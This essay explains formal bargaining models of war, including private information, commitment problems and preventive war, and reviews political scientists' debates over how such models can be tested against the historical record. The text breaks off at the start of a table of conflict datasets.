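# Testing formal models of war, and what the tests imply for arguments about AI and war

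## What do formal models of war claim?

Formal models of war are mathematical descriptions of a dispute. The modeller specifies the actors, what each can do, what each knows and how much each values the possible outcomes, then works out when they will settle and when they will fight. *Causes of War*, a survey of the field by Baliga and Sjöström (2024), traces this approach to the economist Thomas Schelling, whose *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) analysed conflicts as bargaining problems. Most formal work now treats war as a breakdown in bargaining. People who argue that advances in artificial intelligence (AI) could lead to war, whether between states or between humans and AI systems, often reason in the same way, so whether these models succeed or fail matters for that debate too.

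Formal models of war start from the puzzle that both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever terms a war ends on, because fighting destroys lives and wealth. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) argues that the usual explanations don't address this. Scholars had said that war happens because no world government exists to prevent it, or because the expected gains exceed the expected costs. Those reasons explain why a state might find war attractive, but not why the two sides failed to find a deal that both would have preferred.

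Fearon considers only states that act as single, rational decision-makers. He sets aside irrational leaders and leaders who benefit from war while others suffer its harms, though he thinks the second group matters a great deal in practice. *The Reasons for Wars* (Jackson and Morelli, 2009) includes that group in a wider list of causes.

### The bargaining range

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1, such as a piece of territory. If they fight, the winner takes everything. A wins with probability 0.6, and war costs A 0.1 and B 0.15, in the same units as the prize. On average, war is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25 to B. A prefers any share above 0.5 to war, and B prefers any share above 0.25, which leaves A less than 0.75. Both therefore prefer any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.75 to war.

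This interval is the bargaining range. If p is A's chance of winning and cA and cB are A's and B's costs of fighting, the range runs from p − cA to p + cB, so its width is the total cost of the war.

Imbalances of power and grievances about the status quo can't explain a war by themselves. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.7, the range of deals both sides prefer to war runs from 0.6 to 0.85. A should get more, but neither side has a new reason to fight. If A instead holds only 0.3 of the territory in the original example, it can credibly threaten war, but B does better to hand over about 0.2 more than to fight.

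In Fearon's model, the costs of war are the harm a side expects from fighting relative to what it would gain by winning. A government that cares enormously about a province therefore has low costs even if it expects heavy casualties. Costs are high when two governments have little to win from each other, even if neither expects much damage.

Fearon's result depends on three assumptions: there is one true probability that A would win, neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and the sides can divide the prize as finely as they like. Under these assumptions, an explanation of war must show what kept the two sides from agreeing on a division inside the bargaining range. Fearon offers two main explanations, private information and commitment problems.

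### Private information

Private information is something that one side knows about its own strength or resolve and the other side doesn't. Suppose, in the same example, that A doesn't know whether B's costs are 0.15, as before, or only 0.05, in which case B will fight rather than let A take more than 0.65. A makes a demand, and B either accepts it or goes to war. A can demand 0.65 and be sure of peace, or demand 0.75 and get it only if B has the higher costs. If the chance of that is q, the larger demand gives A 0.75q + 0.5(1 − q) on average, which exceeds 0.65 when q is above 0.6. So if A thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that B has the lower costs, it will make the larger demand and accept a 30 per cent risk of war.

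Neither side has reasoned badly here, and they agree completely about who is stronger. Fearon used this kind of model to argue against the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who had claimed that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength.

Such disagreement can still cause a war. If A thinks it would win with probability 0.75 while B thinks B would win with probability 0.6, A insists on at least 0.65 and B will concede at most 0.55. The range vanishes whenever the sum of the two estimates exceeds 1 by more than the total costs. Fearon's historical example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, which Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about an even chance if it attacked at once, and Japan had far better intelligence about Russian weaknesses than Russia had about Japan's newly reformed army.

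Ignorance alone doesn't explain war, because both sides lose by a needless war and A could simply ask B about its costs. Fearon argues that A would learn nothing by asking, because B would give the same reply whatever its true costs, since looking tough brings better terms. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". The Japanese faced a further problem, because explaining how they would win might have helped Russia to stop them. To be believed, a state has to do something that a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising its army, and such steps carry their own risk of war.

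War is harder to avoid by bargaining when strength is private than when only costs are. If everyone knows the odds and only the costs are private, Baliga and Sjöström point out, a mediator can propose dividing the prize in proportion to the odds, and each side will accept, whatever its costs. When strength is private, there may be no such proposal. Jackson and Morelli imagine a country that is equally likely to be strong, and win with probability 3/4, or weak, and win with probability 1/4. A deal that always keeps the peace must give the country, if strong, at least 3/4 of the prize less its war costs. If weak, it can get the same share by pretending to be strong. The opponent may then be left with only 1/4 plus the country's war costs, while fighting would give it 1/2 on average, less its own costs. If the two sides' costs add up to less than a quarter of the prize, no bargaining procedure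 can rule out war.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, sees two weaknesses in this account. First, years of fighting should teach each side what the other can do, yet some wars go on long after that. Second, the standard models imply that a state that knew everything about its opponent would always rather buy it off than fight. Powell contrasts this with Britain in the 1930s. British leaders made concessions while they were unsure of Hitler's aims, and became less willing to satisfy him as they learned more. A few days before the war, Lord Halifax, the foreign secretary, wrote that he could see no way to accommodate Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East. On this reading, at least some wars need an explanation that holds even when states have full information.

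### Promises that neither side can enforce

A commitment problem arises when both sides prefer some deal to war, but one side would later gain by breaking the deal and no outside authority can enforce it.

Indivisible stakes are another possible explanation for war. If A and B are fighting over a throne that only one prince can occupy, there may be no division inside the bargaining range. Fearon accepted this logic but doubted that it explains much. States can usually add money or concessions on other issues, as when the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. They could in principle also take turns or draw lots, as Mafia families reportedly did with construction contracts. Fearon suspected that when states don't make such deals, the obstacle is usually domestic politics rather than the stakes themselves.

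Powell argued that indivisibility is itself a commitment problem. Suppose the prize in the first example can't be divided. War gives it to A with probability 0.6 and to B with probability 0.4, and after subtracting the damage from fighting, war is worth 0.5 to A and 0.25 to B on average. If they drew lots with the same odds instead, the draw would be worth 0.6 and 0.4, so both prefer it beforehand. But the loser of the draw would have nothing and could still start a war worth 0.5 to A or 0.25 to B. The peaceful deal fails because neither side can credibly promise to accept losing. I think the logic is right, though Baliga and Sjöström add that pride or ideology may rule out drawing lots in the first place.

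### Pre-emptive and preventive war

Commitment problems can lead to two kinds of war with confusingly similar names. A state fights a pre-emptive war to forestall an attack it believes is imminent. It fights a preventive war to stop a long-term loss of relative power, even if nobody is about to attack it.

Pre-emption requires an advantage to striking first. Suppose that A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks and 0.45 if B attacks, with costs of 0.1 for A and 0.15 for B, as before. A can get 0.75 − 0.1 = 0.65 by attacking, so it needs at least that much to hold back. B can get 0.55 − 0.15 = 0.4 by attacking, so it will leave A at most 0.6. No division therefore gives both sides enough to hold back. In Fearon's general version, this happens when the gap between A's chances of winning in the two cases exceeds the two sides' total costs of war. He doubted that first-strike advantages are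 often this large, since the European powers had lived in peace with the same weapons before July 1914. He thought it more likely that these advantages narrow the range of divisions both sides would accept, and so make other problems harder to solve.

Preventive war can occur without such an advantage, but modeling it requires more than one period. Suppose A and B divide a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 in each of T later periods. The winner of a war today gets the prize in every period. War imposes one-time costs of cA on A and cB on B, and both sides value future periods as much as the present. A's chance of winning is pH (high) today and pL (low) in every later period.

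If A fights today, it wins 1 + T periods' worth of the prize with probability pH, so war gives it on average:

pH(1 + T) − cA

If A waits, the most that B can hand over today is the whole prize, worth 1. What B can promise for later is more limited. Once the shift has happened, B can always go to war itself, which would be worth T(1 − pL) − cB. B will never settle for less than that, whatever it said earlier. Out of the T later prizes, A can therefore count on at most:

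T − [T(1 − pL) − cB] = T × pL + cB

Peace gives A no more than 1 + T × pL + cB in all. A fights if war gives it more than the best peace that B can credibly offer:

pH(1 + T) − cA > 1 + T × pL + cB

Collecting terms gives the condition for preventive war:

pH + T(pH − pL) − (cA + cB) > 1

B's costs appear alongside A's because they make B willing to concede a little more later. Baliga and Sjöström derive the equivalent result for a dispute with no final period, and it also includes both sides' costs.

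With one later period, pH = 0.9 and total costs of 0.2, the condition becomes 1.6 − pL > 1, so A fights when pL is below 0.6. If pL is 0.5 and each side's costs are 0.1, war today gives A 1.7 and B 0.1. Both would prefer a deal in which A takes everything today and 0.75 tomorrow, which gives A a total of 1.75 and B 0.25. But tomorrow B could get 0.4 by fighting, so it would refuse 0.25. A knows this today, so it fights.

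In Powell's general account of such results, war follows when power shifts by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, what B can secure by force rises from 0.1 today to 0.4 tomorrow, and this gain of 0.3 exceeds the 0.2 saved by not fighting. Powell shows that the same condition covers pre-emption, because a state that passes up the first strike gives its opponent the advantage.

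The number of later periods matters as much as the size of the shift. With pH = 0.9 and total costs of 0.2, A's chance of winning has to fall by more than 0.3 for A to fight if there is one later period, but by only 0.1 if there are three and 0.03 if there are ten. This is because B can hand over today's prize only once, while A loses in every later period. If A starts out weaker, the fall has to be larger, and at pH = 0.5 with one later period, no fall is large enough.

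These thresholds depend heavily on how the model treats losses from war. If war causes a one-time loss, almost any lasting shift is enough for war when the future is long enough. In Powell's model, war permanently destroys a fixed fraction d of the prize. For very patient states, his condition for war then requires a shift larger than d/(1 − d). If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the declining state's chance of winning must fall by more than 0.25, however long the future is.

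Whether A fights also depends on who sets the terms later. In the derivation above, A got the best deal that B could credibly offer. In Fearon's model, the rising state makes the demands and leaves the declining state with only what it could get by fighting. In the two-period example, A would then get only pL − cA tomorrow, its costs would cancel out of the comparison, and it would fight whenever pL was below 0.8. When pL is between 0.6 and 0.8, the bargaining procedure therefore determines whether there is war.

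A need not expect an attack for this argument to hold. If A waits, the model predicts that B will demand more and A will give way without a war, because fighting has become a worse option for A. In Fearon's account, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown stronger. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Nobody thought that Iraq would go on to invade the United States, but an Iraq that dominated the oil supply could have extracted concessions for years. The problem also depends on A's inability to bind itself to fight later rather than accept worse terms. If it could, its bargaining position wouldn't erode and it would have no reason to attack now.

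B has good reason to try to prevent the war, since A would attack while B is weak. B could give up some of the sources of its future strength, which is how Fearon interprets the old European practice of territorial "compensation". It could also try to borrow from a third party to pay A more today, but Baliga and Sjöström note that the lender would have the same doubt about B's promises.

Transfers can also make matters worse when the thing transferred is a source of power. A state that gives up a mountain pass today is less able to refuse the next demand. Powell mentions Czechoslovakia in 1938 and the Golan Heights in 1967 as examples. But Fearon later showed that if each small concession shifts power only slightly, the weaker side keeps conceding and the two never fight. Bargaining breaks down when a single concession produces a jump in power, and Powell calculates that the jump must be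 fairly large.

### What a test would have to observe

Testing the preventive-war argument would require knowing each side's chance of winning now, its chance later, how soon the shift in power comes and how long it lasts. The result of a war doesn't reveal what those chances were before the decision whether to fight.

It would need the costs of war to each side, relative to how much that side valued the stakes, and some idea of whether those costs were temporary or permanent. Peace also has costs. Powell points out that a state may fight because deterring its rival forever is too expensive, and quotes President Eisenhower worrying in 1953 that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union might "drive us to war".

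The next step is to ask what transfers were possible: how much the rising side could have handed over at once, whether the transfer itself would have changed the balance of power, and who would have set the terms afterwards. A war that looks inevitable when the sides can trade only land may be avoidable if they can also trade money or limits on arms.

The last quantities are beliefs, which are the hardest to observe because leaders often have good reason to hide them. Leaders act on the shift and the costs they expect, and each side also has to guess what the other expects.

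## What would count as a test of such a model?

Researchers can't directly observe most of the quantities in a formal model of war, so they usually test such models indirectly. They derive a prediction from the model, such as that rivals will fight less often when war costs more, and check whether it holds. Political scientists have argued since the 1990s about how much such a check can prove about the model, and some say it proves nothing.

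### Hypotheses that could fail

The argument began outside the study of war, with Green and Shapiro's *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory* (1994), which examined research on voting, parties and collective action that treats people as rational decision-makers. Formal models of war are also part of rational choice theory. Green and Shapiro thought that very few of the theory's elaborate models had survived a serious comparison with evidence.

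Green and Shapiro complained that theorists adjust their models after seeing the results. If people behave in a way that a model rules out, the theorist can give them a new goal, different information or more tolerance for risk until the model fits. Likewise, a theorist who finds no private information behind a war could look for a commitment problem instead. Green and Shapiro also objected when theorists dropped a topic because the evidence had gone against them, without a theoretical reason for excluding it. They wanted researchers to name a credible rival explanation in advance and specify what evidence would favour it.

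Johnson (1996), in *How Not to Criticize Rational Choice Theory*, conceded that far more theory had been developed than tested. But he argued that rationality alone predicts almost nothing. To predict what a rational government will do, a modeller has to specify what it wants, what it knows and how it feels about risk. When the model fails, the sensible conclusion is that the modeller got one of these details wrong. He added that we can only judge a research tradition against a rival, and that Green and Shapiro hadn't offered one.

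This is a better defense of the assumption of rationality than of any particular model. A model of private information that gets a group of wars wrong has failed for those wars, even if someone later builds a better one. A theorist who repairs a model after a failure needs to test it on new cases, because the repair was designed to fit the old ones.

Walt (1999), in *Rigor or Rigor Mortis?*, applied the complaint to the study of war. He wanted theories to be consistent and precise, original, and supported by evidence. He accepted that mathematics helps with consistency, but cared more about originality and evidence. He counted 89 articles with formal models published in four journals between 1989 and 1998, and only 35 of them contained systematic evidence. He listed Fearon's 1995 article among works with no empirical evidence, evidently not counting its historical examples.

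Walt also pointed out that some models are hard to contradict because they allow several equilibria. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing only its own. In one equilibrium of a deterrence model, a strong defender always retaliates against a first challenge, which helps to deter the next one. A critic found a second equilibrium, in which no defender retaliates and the challenger always challenges again. A researcher can't determine by logic alone which of these to expect.

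He was no more impressed when theorists did test their models. *War and Reason* (1992), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman, models a dispute with eight possible outcomes and compares its predictions with 707 observations of pairs of European states between 1815 and 1970. Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman tested most hypotheses one outcome at a time, checking whether the model correctly predicted that the outcome would or wouldn't occur. Suppose the model predicts that A will capitulate, but A starts a war instead. This counts as a success in the test for "B acquiesces", because the model didn't predict that B would acquiesce and B didn't. The 442 cases in that test where acquiescence was neither predicted nor observed include both correct predictions and failures of this kind.

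The book's case studies had other problems. In 1898 France backed down from a confrontation with Britain at Fashoda, on the upper Nile. The model implies that France preferred backing down to war, but the only evidence the book offers about French preferences is the foreign minister's remark that war was better than dishonour. Walt allowed that the minister was probably bluffing, but that leaves the case with no independent evidence of what France wanted. In a case about Cyprus, the authors treated the Greek military dictatorship as if it faced constraints typical of a democracy, which let them fit the case to a prediction about democracies.

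In *The Modeling Enterprise and Security Studies* (1999), Robert Powell instead took the 40 per cent of articles in Walt's count that had evidence as a sign that formal theorists do care about testing. He noted that some of the most influential informal works on international politics contain no systematic tests either.

Powell also argued that nobody can test a theory without knowing what it predicts, and that informal arguments often leave this unclear. Walt had treated the cost of fighting as essentially the same as the balance between offence and defence. Suppose, as in the example of pre-emptive war, that a state wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks and 0.45 if its rival does. If fighting costs it c either way, attacking is worth 0.75 − c and being attacked is worth 0.45 − c. The advantage of attacking is the difference, 0.3, whatever c is. On this definition, a researcher can't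 learn anything about the advantage of striking first by measuring the cost of war.

Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow, in *Sorting Through the Wealth of Notions* (1999), gave a related reason for putting consistency first. Any conclusion follows from contradictory assumptions, so no evidence could count against a theory that contains them. They used a mistake of their own to show how formal work exposes errors. With a colleague, they had announced a surprising equilibrium that turned out to rest on faulty mathematics. Because they had stated every assumption, the error was easy to establish and indisputable.

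These replies show why a clear and consistent model is easier to test, but they don't make the tests in *War and Reason* any stronger. Walt's count can't settle the matter for either side, because an article can contain plenty of data without including a test that its model could fail.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) tried to bring formal and empirical work together at a workshop in July 2001, which led to a funding programme called Empirical Implications of Theoretical Models (EITM). For the NSF's *EITM Workshop Report*, one participant looked at 34 articles from the *American Political Science Review*, about half from 1981 and the rest from 1998. Five were formal, 29 were purely empirical, and none combined the two. The participants recommended summer schools, workshops and research groups, and wanted the NSF to require both a formal and an empirical part in every proposal. The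 funding was due to end in 2010, according to the NSF's review, *A Workshop on the Integration of Emerging Formal and Empirical Methods* (2010).

Such a rule makes it harder to publish models with no observable consequences, but it does not establish what a researcher learns about a model when its prediction comes true.

### Models as maps

Kevin Clarke and David Primo think nothing would count as a test. They make the argument in their book *A Model Discipline* (2012) and summarise it in *The Modeling Enterprise in International Relations* (2013). If a model's assumptions are true, whatever follows from them is also true, so there is no need to test it. If the assumptions are false, the conclusions may be true or false, so we learn nothing about the model by testing them. The assumptions of political science are always false to some degree, since governments, for instance, are not single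 decision-makers.

Clarke and Primo propose treating models like maps. An old map of the Boston subway shows the neighbourhood of Mattapan south of the city of Braintree, when it is actually to the north. Passengers don't mind, because they can still use the map to get to the right station. Clarke and Primo argue that a map is neither true nor false, and should be judged by whether it serves its purpose. Models can serve several purposes, such as organising what we know, exploring possible explanations or making predictions, and only some of these require data. They therefore see little reason to put a formal model and a statistical one in the same article, which is nearly the opposite of what the NSF wanted.

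Lauderdale (2012), in a review of *A Model Discipline*, liked the comparison of models with maps but thought it held theorists to too low a standard. Clarke and Primo say that checking a statistical model's assumptions is crucial but checking a theoretical model's is unimportant, because theoretical assumptions are never exactly true. But statistical assumptions are never exactly true either. Lauderdale argued that if models are judged by their usefulness, more credible assumptions generally make them more useful, just as a map of Narnia is little help in London. A reader's comment on Duck of Minerva's *Models Maps and Simplifying Assumptions* (2012) makes the same point with the London Underground map, which is useful because it shows the lines and stations correctly.

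The objection seems correct. A subway map can distort distances and still be useful, but not if it puts the stations in the wrong order. Similarly, a bargaining model can ignore cabinet politics and still be useful for judging whether a power shift is dangerous, but only if larger shifts do make war more likely, other things being equal. A test can show whether they do without showing that every assumption in the model is true.

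How much testing a model needs depends on what someone claims for it. Fearon's models show that two rational states could end up in a war both would rather avoid, and a valid derivation is enough to establish this possibility. But someone who claims that private information caused most past wars, or that inspections would prevent the next one, needs evidence.

It can also be hard to tell whether a theory is useful or merely influential. *International Relations as a Social Science* (Frieden and Lake 2005) credits nuclear deterrence theory with guiding American policy for decades, even though there were few ways to test it, and counts this as a success for rigorous theory. But the theory's influence shows only that policymakers found it persuasive. The absence of nuclear war is consistent with the theory, but we would also expect it if neither superpower had ever wanted to attack.

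Clarke and Primo do accept one kind of test, in which researchers compare several explanations to see which fits the evidence best. Johnson would agree, and so would Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow, who consider a theory falsified when an alternative fits its range of predictions better. The comparison works only if the explanations lead to different predictions.

### Predictions that rival models share

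The examples of private information and preventive war each describe a dispute. In the first, A thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that B's costs of war are 0.05 and a 70 per cent chance that they are 0.15. A demands 0.75 of the prize and accepts a 30 per cent risk of war. In the second, neither side has private information, but A's chance of winning will fall from 0.9 today to 0.5 tomorrow, so A attacks.

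If A's costs of war rise from 0.1 to 0.3, neither dispute leads to war. In the first, the large demand is worth 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.615 to A, so A makes the smaller demand of 0.65, which B always accepts. In the second, war is worth 2 × 0.9 − 0.3 = 1.5 to A, while the best credible peace is still worth 1.6, so A doesn't attack.

Both models predict that higher costs lead to peace. Finding that they do would be some evidence against theories in which costs don't matter, but it wouldn't show whether private information or a commitment problem had caused the fighting.

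To separate them, the researcher needs a change that affects only one of the two problems. Suppose A's costs are 0.1 again and inspectors establish B's true costs. In the first dispute, A can then demand exactly what B will accept. In the second, A already knew those costs, so it still attacks. An outside power that could enforce B's promises would prevent the war in the second dispute but would not reduce A's uncertainty in the first.

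### Predictions that hold for any bargaining procedure

Even two models of the same problem can make different predictions, because the modeller has to decide who makes offers, in what order, and whether a state can attack after a deal. No laws settle these questions for a crisis, as they do for an election. In the preventive-war example, if A's chance of winning was going to fall to 0.7, whether A attacked depended on who would set the terms afterwards.

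In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) looked for predictions that don't depend on these choices. Their approach, which they call game-free, uses a theorem from economics, the revelation principle.

A referee could replace any bargaining procedure, however complicated, in which each side plays its best strategy. The referee would ask each side to report its private information, then impose the outcome that the original bargaining would have produced for states of that kind. Neither side could gain by lying, because a lie would only get it the outcome of behaving like a different kind of state, and it could have behaved that way in the original bargaining. So anything true of every procedure with truthful reports is also true of every other procedure.

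Suppose that B's costs are either low (cL) or high (cH), that everyone knows the odds of victory, and that A's costs are unrelated to B's. Let wL and wH be the chances of war after B reports low or high costs. Let sL and sH be everything else B can expect after each report, including what it would win in a war. If B's costs are low, telling the truth must be at least as good as lying:

sL − wL × cL ≥ sH − wH × cL

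The same must hold if B's costs are high:

sH − wH × cH ≥ sL − wL × cH

Adding the two conditions makes sL and sH cancel, which leaves:

(wL − wH) × (cH − cL) ≥ 0

Since cH is larger than cL, wL is at least as large as wH. So a state with lower private costs is at least as likely to end up at war, whatever the procedure.

Fey and Ramsay show that the earlier contrast between private costs and private strength also holds for any procedure in which either side can refuse a deal and fight. They add that when only costs are private, a procedure that always keeps the peace can't base its terms on either side's costs. Where private strength would otherwise make some risk of war unavoidable, a third party could remove that risk by subsidising the settlement.

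These results help a researcher interpret a failed prediction. If a prediction depends on who makes the first offer, its failure may only mean that the modeller chose the wrong bargaining procedure. But under every procedure, the model predicts that states with low private costs are at least as likely to fight as otherwise identical states with high ones. If the high-cost states fought more often, a more basic assumption would have to be wrong, such as that states act rationally or that they agree on the odds. Because the prediction holds for every procedure, confirming it can't show which one real states use. A finding that costs made no difference would also be consistent with the model.

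### Comparing the same things

Even this general prediction is hard to test, because it compares a low-cost B with a high-cost B that looks the same to A, while researchers usually have to compare countries whose costs differ visibly.

Suppose that in the first dispute, with A's costs at 0.1, there is now an 80 per cent chance that B's costs are 0.15 and a 20 per cent chance that they are 0.05. A demands 0.75, and the risk of war is 20 per cent. Then suppose everyone learns that war would cost B an extra 0.1 in either case. A raises its demand to 0.85, and the risk of war is still 20 per cent. Someone who compared the two situations would find that B's costs made no difference to the risk of war, even though in both situations B fights only if its costs are the lower of the two possibilities. The political scientist Erik Gartzke has argued that this kind of problem is pervasive, because rival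 governments can often observe what researchers can observe.

*Theory and Credibility* (2021), by Scott Ashworth, Christopher Berry and Ethan Bueno de Mesquita (not the co-author of *War and Reason*), focuses on the match between theory and evidence. A comparative static describes what happens when one quantity in a model changes and the others stay fixed. A good research design is also meant to isolate the effect of a single change. It can test the comparative static only if both concern the same change and hold the same things fixed.

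A railway to the border, for example, may shift power towards the country that builds it. It may also increase trade, which gives both countries more to lose from war, and speed up mobilisation, which makes a surprise attack more tempting. A study could measure the overall effect of such railways on war without testing the preventive-war model, which predicts only the effect of the power shift. To test it, the researcher would have to find railways that affected only the balance of power, or extend the model to include the other effects.

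Ashworth, Berry and Bueno de Mesquita, like Clarke and Primo, don't require a model to be true in every detail. They require it to resemble the real situation in the respects that produce the prediction. They also encourage researchers to derive further predictions from a model, especially predictions that differ from those of rival mechanisms.

This standard is a better guide to testing than a demand for more data or an appeal to usefulness, but it is hard to meet. Few events change only the balance between major powers. Researchers who insisted on a close match might end up studying the conflicts that happen to provide one rather than the wars that matter most.

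One response is to combine several kinds of evidence. Jim Granato and Frank Scioli, who ran the NSF programme, made this case in Innovations Report's *Rethinking the science of politics*, arguing that formal models, case studies and statistics can each produce faulty results when researchers rely on one alone. The main kinds of evidence about models of war have different weaknesses:

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
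|---|---|---|
| Statistical record of disputes and wars | Whether a predicted pattern holds across many cases, and how strong it is | Leaders choose which disputes to start and which to settle, so wars and peaceful disputes differ in ways the data may not capture. Measures of power and costs are often crude. |
| Structural estimation, which fits a model's own equations to data | Plausible values for hidden quantities, such as the costs of war, if the model is roughly right | A wrong model can fit the data well and still give wrong values for those quantities. |
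| Natural experiment | Whether an outside change in one suspected cause affected violence, and by how much | The event may have changed several things at once. The effect may differ elsewhere, and several mechanisms may explain it. |
| Single case | What leaders knew, feared and considered, and whether the steps of an explanation happened in the right order | Leaders bluff and justify themselves. A researcher can choose cases or documents that fit the theory. |
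| Laboratory experiment | Whether people respond as predicted when the researcher controls the odds, the costs and what each side knows | Volunteers playing for small sums may not behave like governments deciding whether to fight. |

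## How far can the record of past wars test the models?

Political scientists have records of thousands of disputes between states from 1816 onward, only a few of which became wars. One way to test bargaining models is to look for what sets those few apart. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argued that this search can't find much even with perfect data, at least for wars that start because of private information.

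### Why visible causes may not predict war

In the bargaining model, a visible advantage in power changes the terms of a settlement but gives neither side a reason to fight. Gartzke extends this reasoning to everything the two sides can observe. If a state knows that mountain countries fight hard, for instance, it will demand less of them. War then starts only because a state misjudged something about its opponent that it couldn't observe. Those mistakes shouldn't follow a pattern, because a rational state would have noticed the pattern and corrected for it.

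Gartzke compares A to an archer who allows for the wind and still misses, but not consistently to one side. Economists similarly argue that share prices already reflect public news, so only surprises move them. Statisticians use "error term" for the part of an outcome that their measured factors don't explain, and Gartzke thinks the causes of war are there.

A small game between two sides, A and B, makes the argument exact. If they fight, A wins with probability p and bears a cost of a. B's cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and m, and only B knows it. A makes one demand, for a share of p + k, where k is the amount beyond its chance of winning. B fights if its cost is below k, which happens with probability k/m.

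Now suppose A considers raising its demand by a tiny amount. If B still accepts, A gains that amount, and the chance of this is 1 − k/m. But the higher demand also pushes a few more possible Bs into war. In those cases A gets p − a instead of p + k, a loss of k + a. Each unit of extra demand adds 1/m to the chance of war, so A's best demand is the one at which gain and loss balance:

1 − k/m = (k + a)/m

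This gives k = (m − a)/2, and the chance of war is:

k/m = (m − a)/(2m)

The balance of power, p, has dropped out. If A's cost is 0.1 and B's cost could be anything up to 0.4, the chance of war is 37.5 per cent. A demands 0.75 of the prize if it would win with probability 0.6, and 0.45 if it would win with probability 0.3, but B is equally likely to refuse either demand. (This fails only when A is so strong that its best demand would exceed the whole prize, which here means p above 0.85.)

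If B's cost can't exceed 0.2, the chance of war falls to 25 per cent. So the chance of war depends on the amount of uncertainty, and a researcher who could measure that uncertainty could tell which crises are more dangerous.

### The mistake in the original proof

In Gartzke's example, two evenly matched states dispute a prize of $100, and war would cost one of them, A, $20. He concluded that A would demand the most that an average opponent would accept, so half of all such crises would end in war. Every sample of wars would then have an equally large "shadow sample" of crises that could have become wars but didn't.

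*Testing War in the Error Term* (Coletta and Gartzke, 2003) corrected the original proof, which had ignored A's own cost of war. That cost makes A more cautious. The chance of war is 30 per cent if B's cost could be anything up to $50, and zero if it can't exceed $20.

The correction rules out a very clean test, which was to collect crises that met the model's conditions and check whether half of them became wars. The corrected model predicts no fixed proportion, so a researcher would need to know the costs to know what proportion to look for. Gartzke had also argued that large samples were the only good way to test such theories, because the same conditions sometimes lead to war and sometimes to peace, and a single case can't show how often. Coletta and Gartzke concluded that large samples have less of an advantage than he had thought.

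The corrected formula also shows that Gartzke's claim was too strong. It holds for the balance of power but not for costs, even when everyone can see them. If A's cost rises from 0.1 to 0.2, with B's still anywhere up to 0.4, the chance of war falls from 37.5 to 25 per cent. It falls by the same amount if A's cost stays at 0.1 and everyone learns that B's lies between 0.1 and 0.5. A does raise its demand when B's costs go up, but by only half as much. (In the earlier example, where B's cost could take just two values, A raised its demand by the full amount and the risk didn't change. Whether bargaining absorbs a visible cost depends on the shape of A's uncertainty.)

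Coletta and Gartzke add that these quantities may be correlated. Suppose war costs democracies 0.15 and other states 0.1, but democracies also tend to face opponents whose costs range up to 0.6 instead of 0.4. The chance of war is then 37.5 per cent for both groups. A researcher who compared them would wrongly conclude that the cost of war makes no difference.

### Measuring what governments don't know

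Gartzke did allow for differences in uncertainty. He expected that states able to signal their resolve credibly would fight less often, because their rivals have less to guess about, and he thought research on peace between democracies might support this.

Governments' uncertainty is harder to observe than their armies. Muhammet Bas (2012), in *Measuring Uncertainty in International Relations*, proposed inferring it from how unpredictable the outcomes of disputes are. Most statistical models of conflict assume that the error term has the same variance in every case, but Bas let the variance change with the features of a dispute. If known facts predict some kinds of dispute badly, the governments involved may also have been uncertain, or the researcher may just have worse data on those disputes. It is hard to tell which from the outcomes alone.

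Arms races are a visible factor that does seem to be associated with escalation. *Simple tests for arms races war* (2025) reviews the long debate about them. In a 1983 study by Paul Diehl, 3 of 13 disputes between states in an arms race led to war (23 per cent), compared with 9 of 73 other disputes (12 per cent). With so few cases, that difference could easily be due to chance. Susan Sample (1997) applied Diehl's index of arms races to a larger set of disputes between major states, and found that 14 of 53 disputes with an arms race led to war (26 per cent), compared with 17 of 204 without one (8 per cent).

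Both governments can see an arms race, so if Gartzke's strongest claim is right, arms races shouldn't predict which disputes escalate. The offer game can fit Sample's finding that they do if untried weapons make each side less sure what a war would cost the other, which amounts to a larger m. But governments may also arm because they already expect a war, or attack because they are losing the race. Sample's numbers are consistent with all three explanations.

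Losing the race would be a commitment problem, and Gartzke's argument doesn't cover those. In the preventive-war model, both sides can see the coming power shift and A attacks anyway. Gartzke thought such wars were rare. He reasoned that if A attacked and stopped B's rise, B would then have cause to fear A, so the fighting should go on until one side couldn't continue. He expected states to foresee such a terrible war and settle. This reasoning seems hasty, because a war could end once it had destroyed the source of the shift, such as a weapons programme. Gartzke also says that he is asserting that preventive wars are rare, not demonstrating it. Whether visible power shifts predict war is therefore a separate empirical question.

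### Who gets into the data

Researchers also face a selection effect when they compare crises that ended in war with crises that didn't. Governments decide which disputes become crises, so a policy that prevents wars can look as if it causes them.

Suppose a great power protects two groups of small countries. It has formal alliances with the first group and has given the second only vague assurances. Each group has 100 hostile neighbours. In the group without alliances, 50 neighbours threaten to attack. The great power warns them, and 30 back down while 20 attack. In the group with alliances, only the 10 most determined neighbours threaten to attack. The great power warns them too, and 2 back down while 8 attack.

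The alliances have cut the number of wars from 20 to 8. But someone who looked only at the crises would find that warnings worked 60 per cent of the time without an alliance and 20 per cent of the time with one. In 1984 Paul Huth and Bruce Russett reported a similar puzzle. In 54 attempts since 1900 to deter an attack on a third country, a formal alliance with that country was associated with failure. Fearon later argued that selection could explain this, since a state that challenges a close ally of a great power has usually already taken the alliance into account.

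One remedy is to include pairs of states that never had a crisis, and another is to build the decision to start a crisis into the statistical model. Both require the researcher to know which states had something to fight about. In a bargaining model, the most successful negotiations happen before anyone makes a threat, and there is no complete record of them.

### What the main datasets count

Four datasets supply most of the evidence on conflict between states.

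| Dataset | What it counts | Size |
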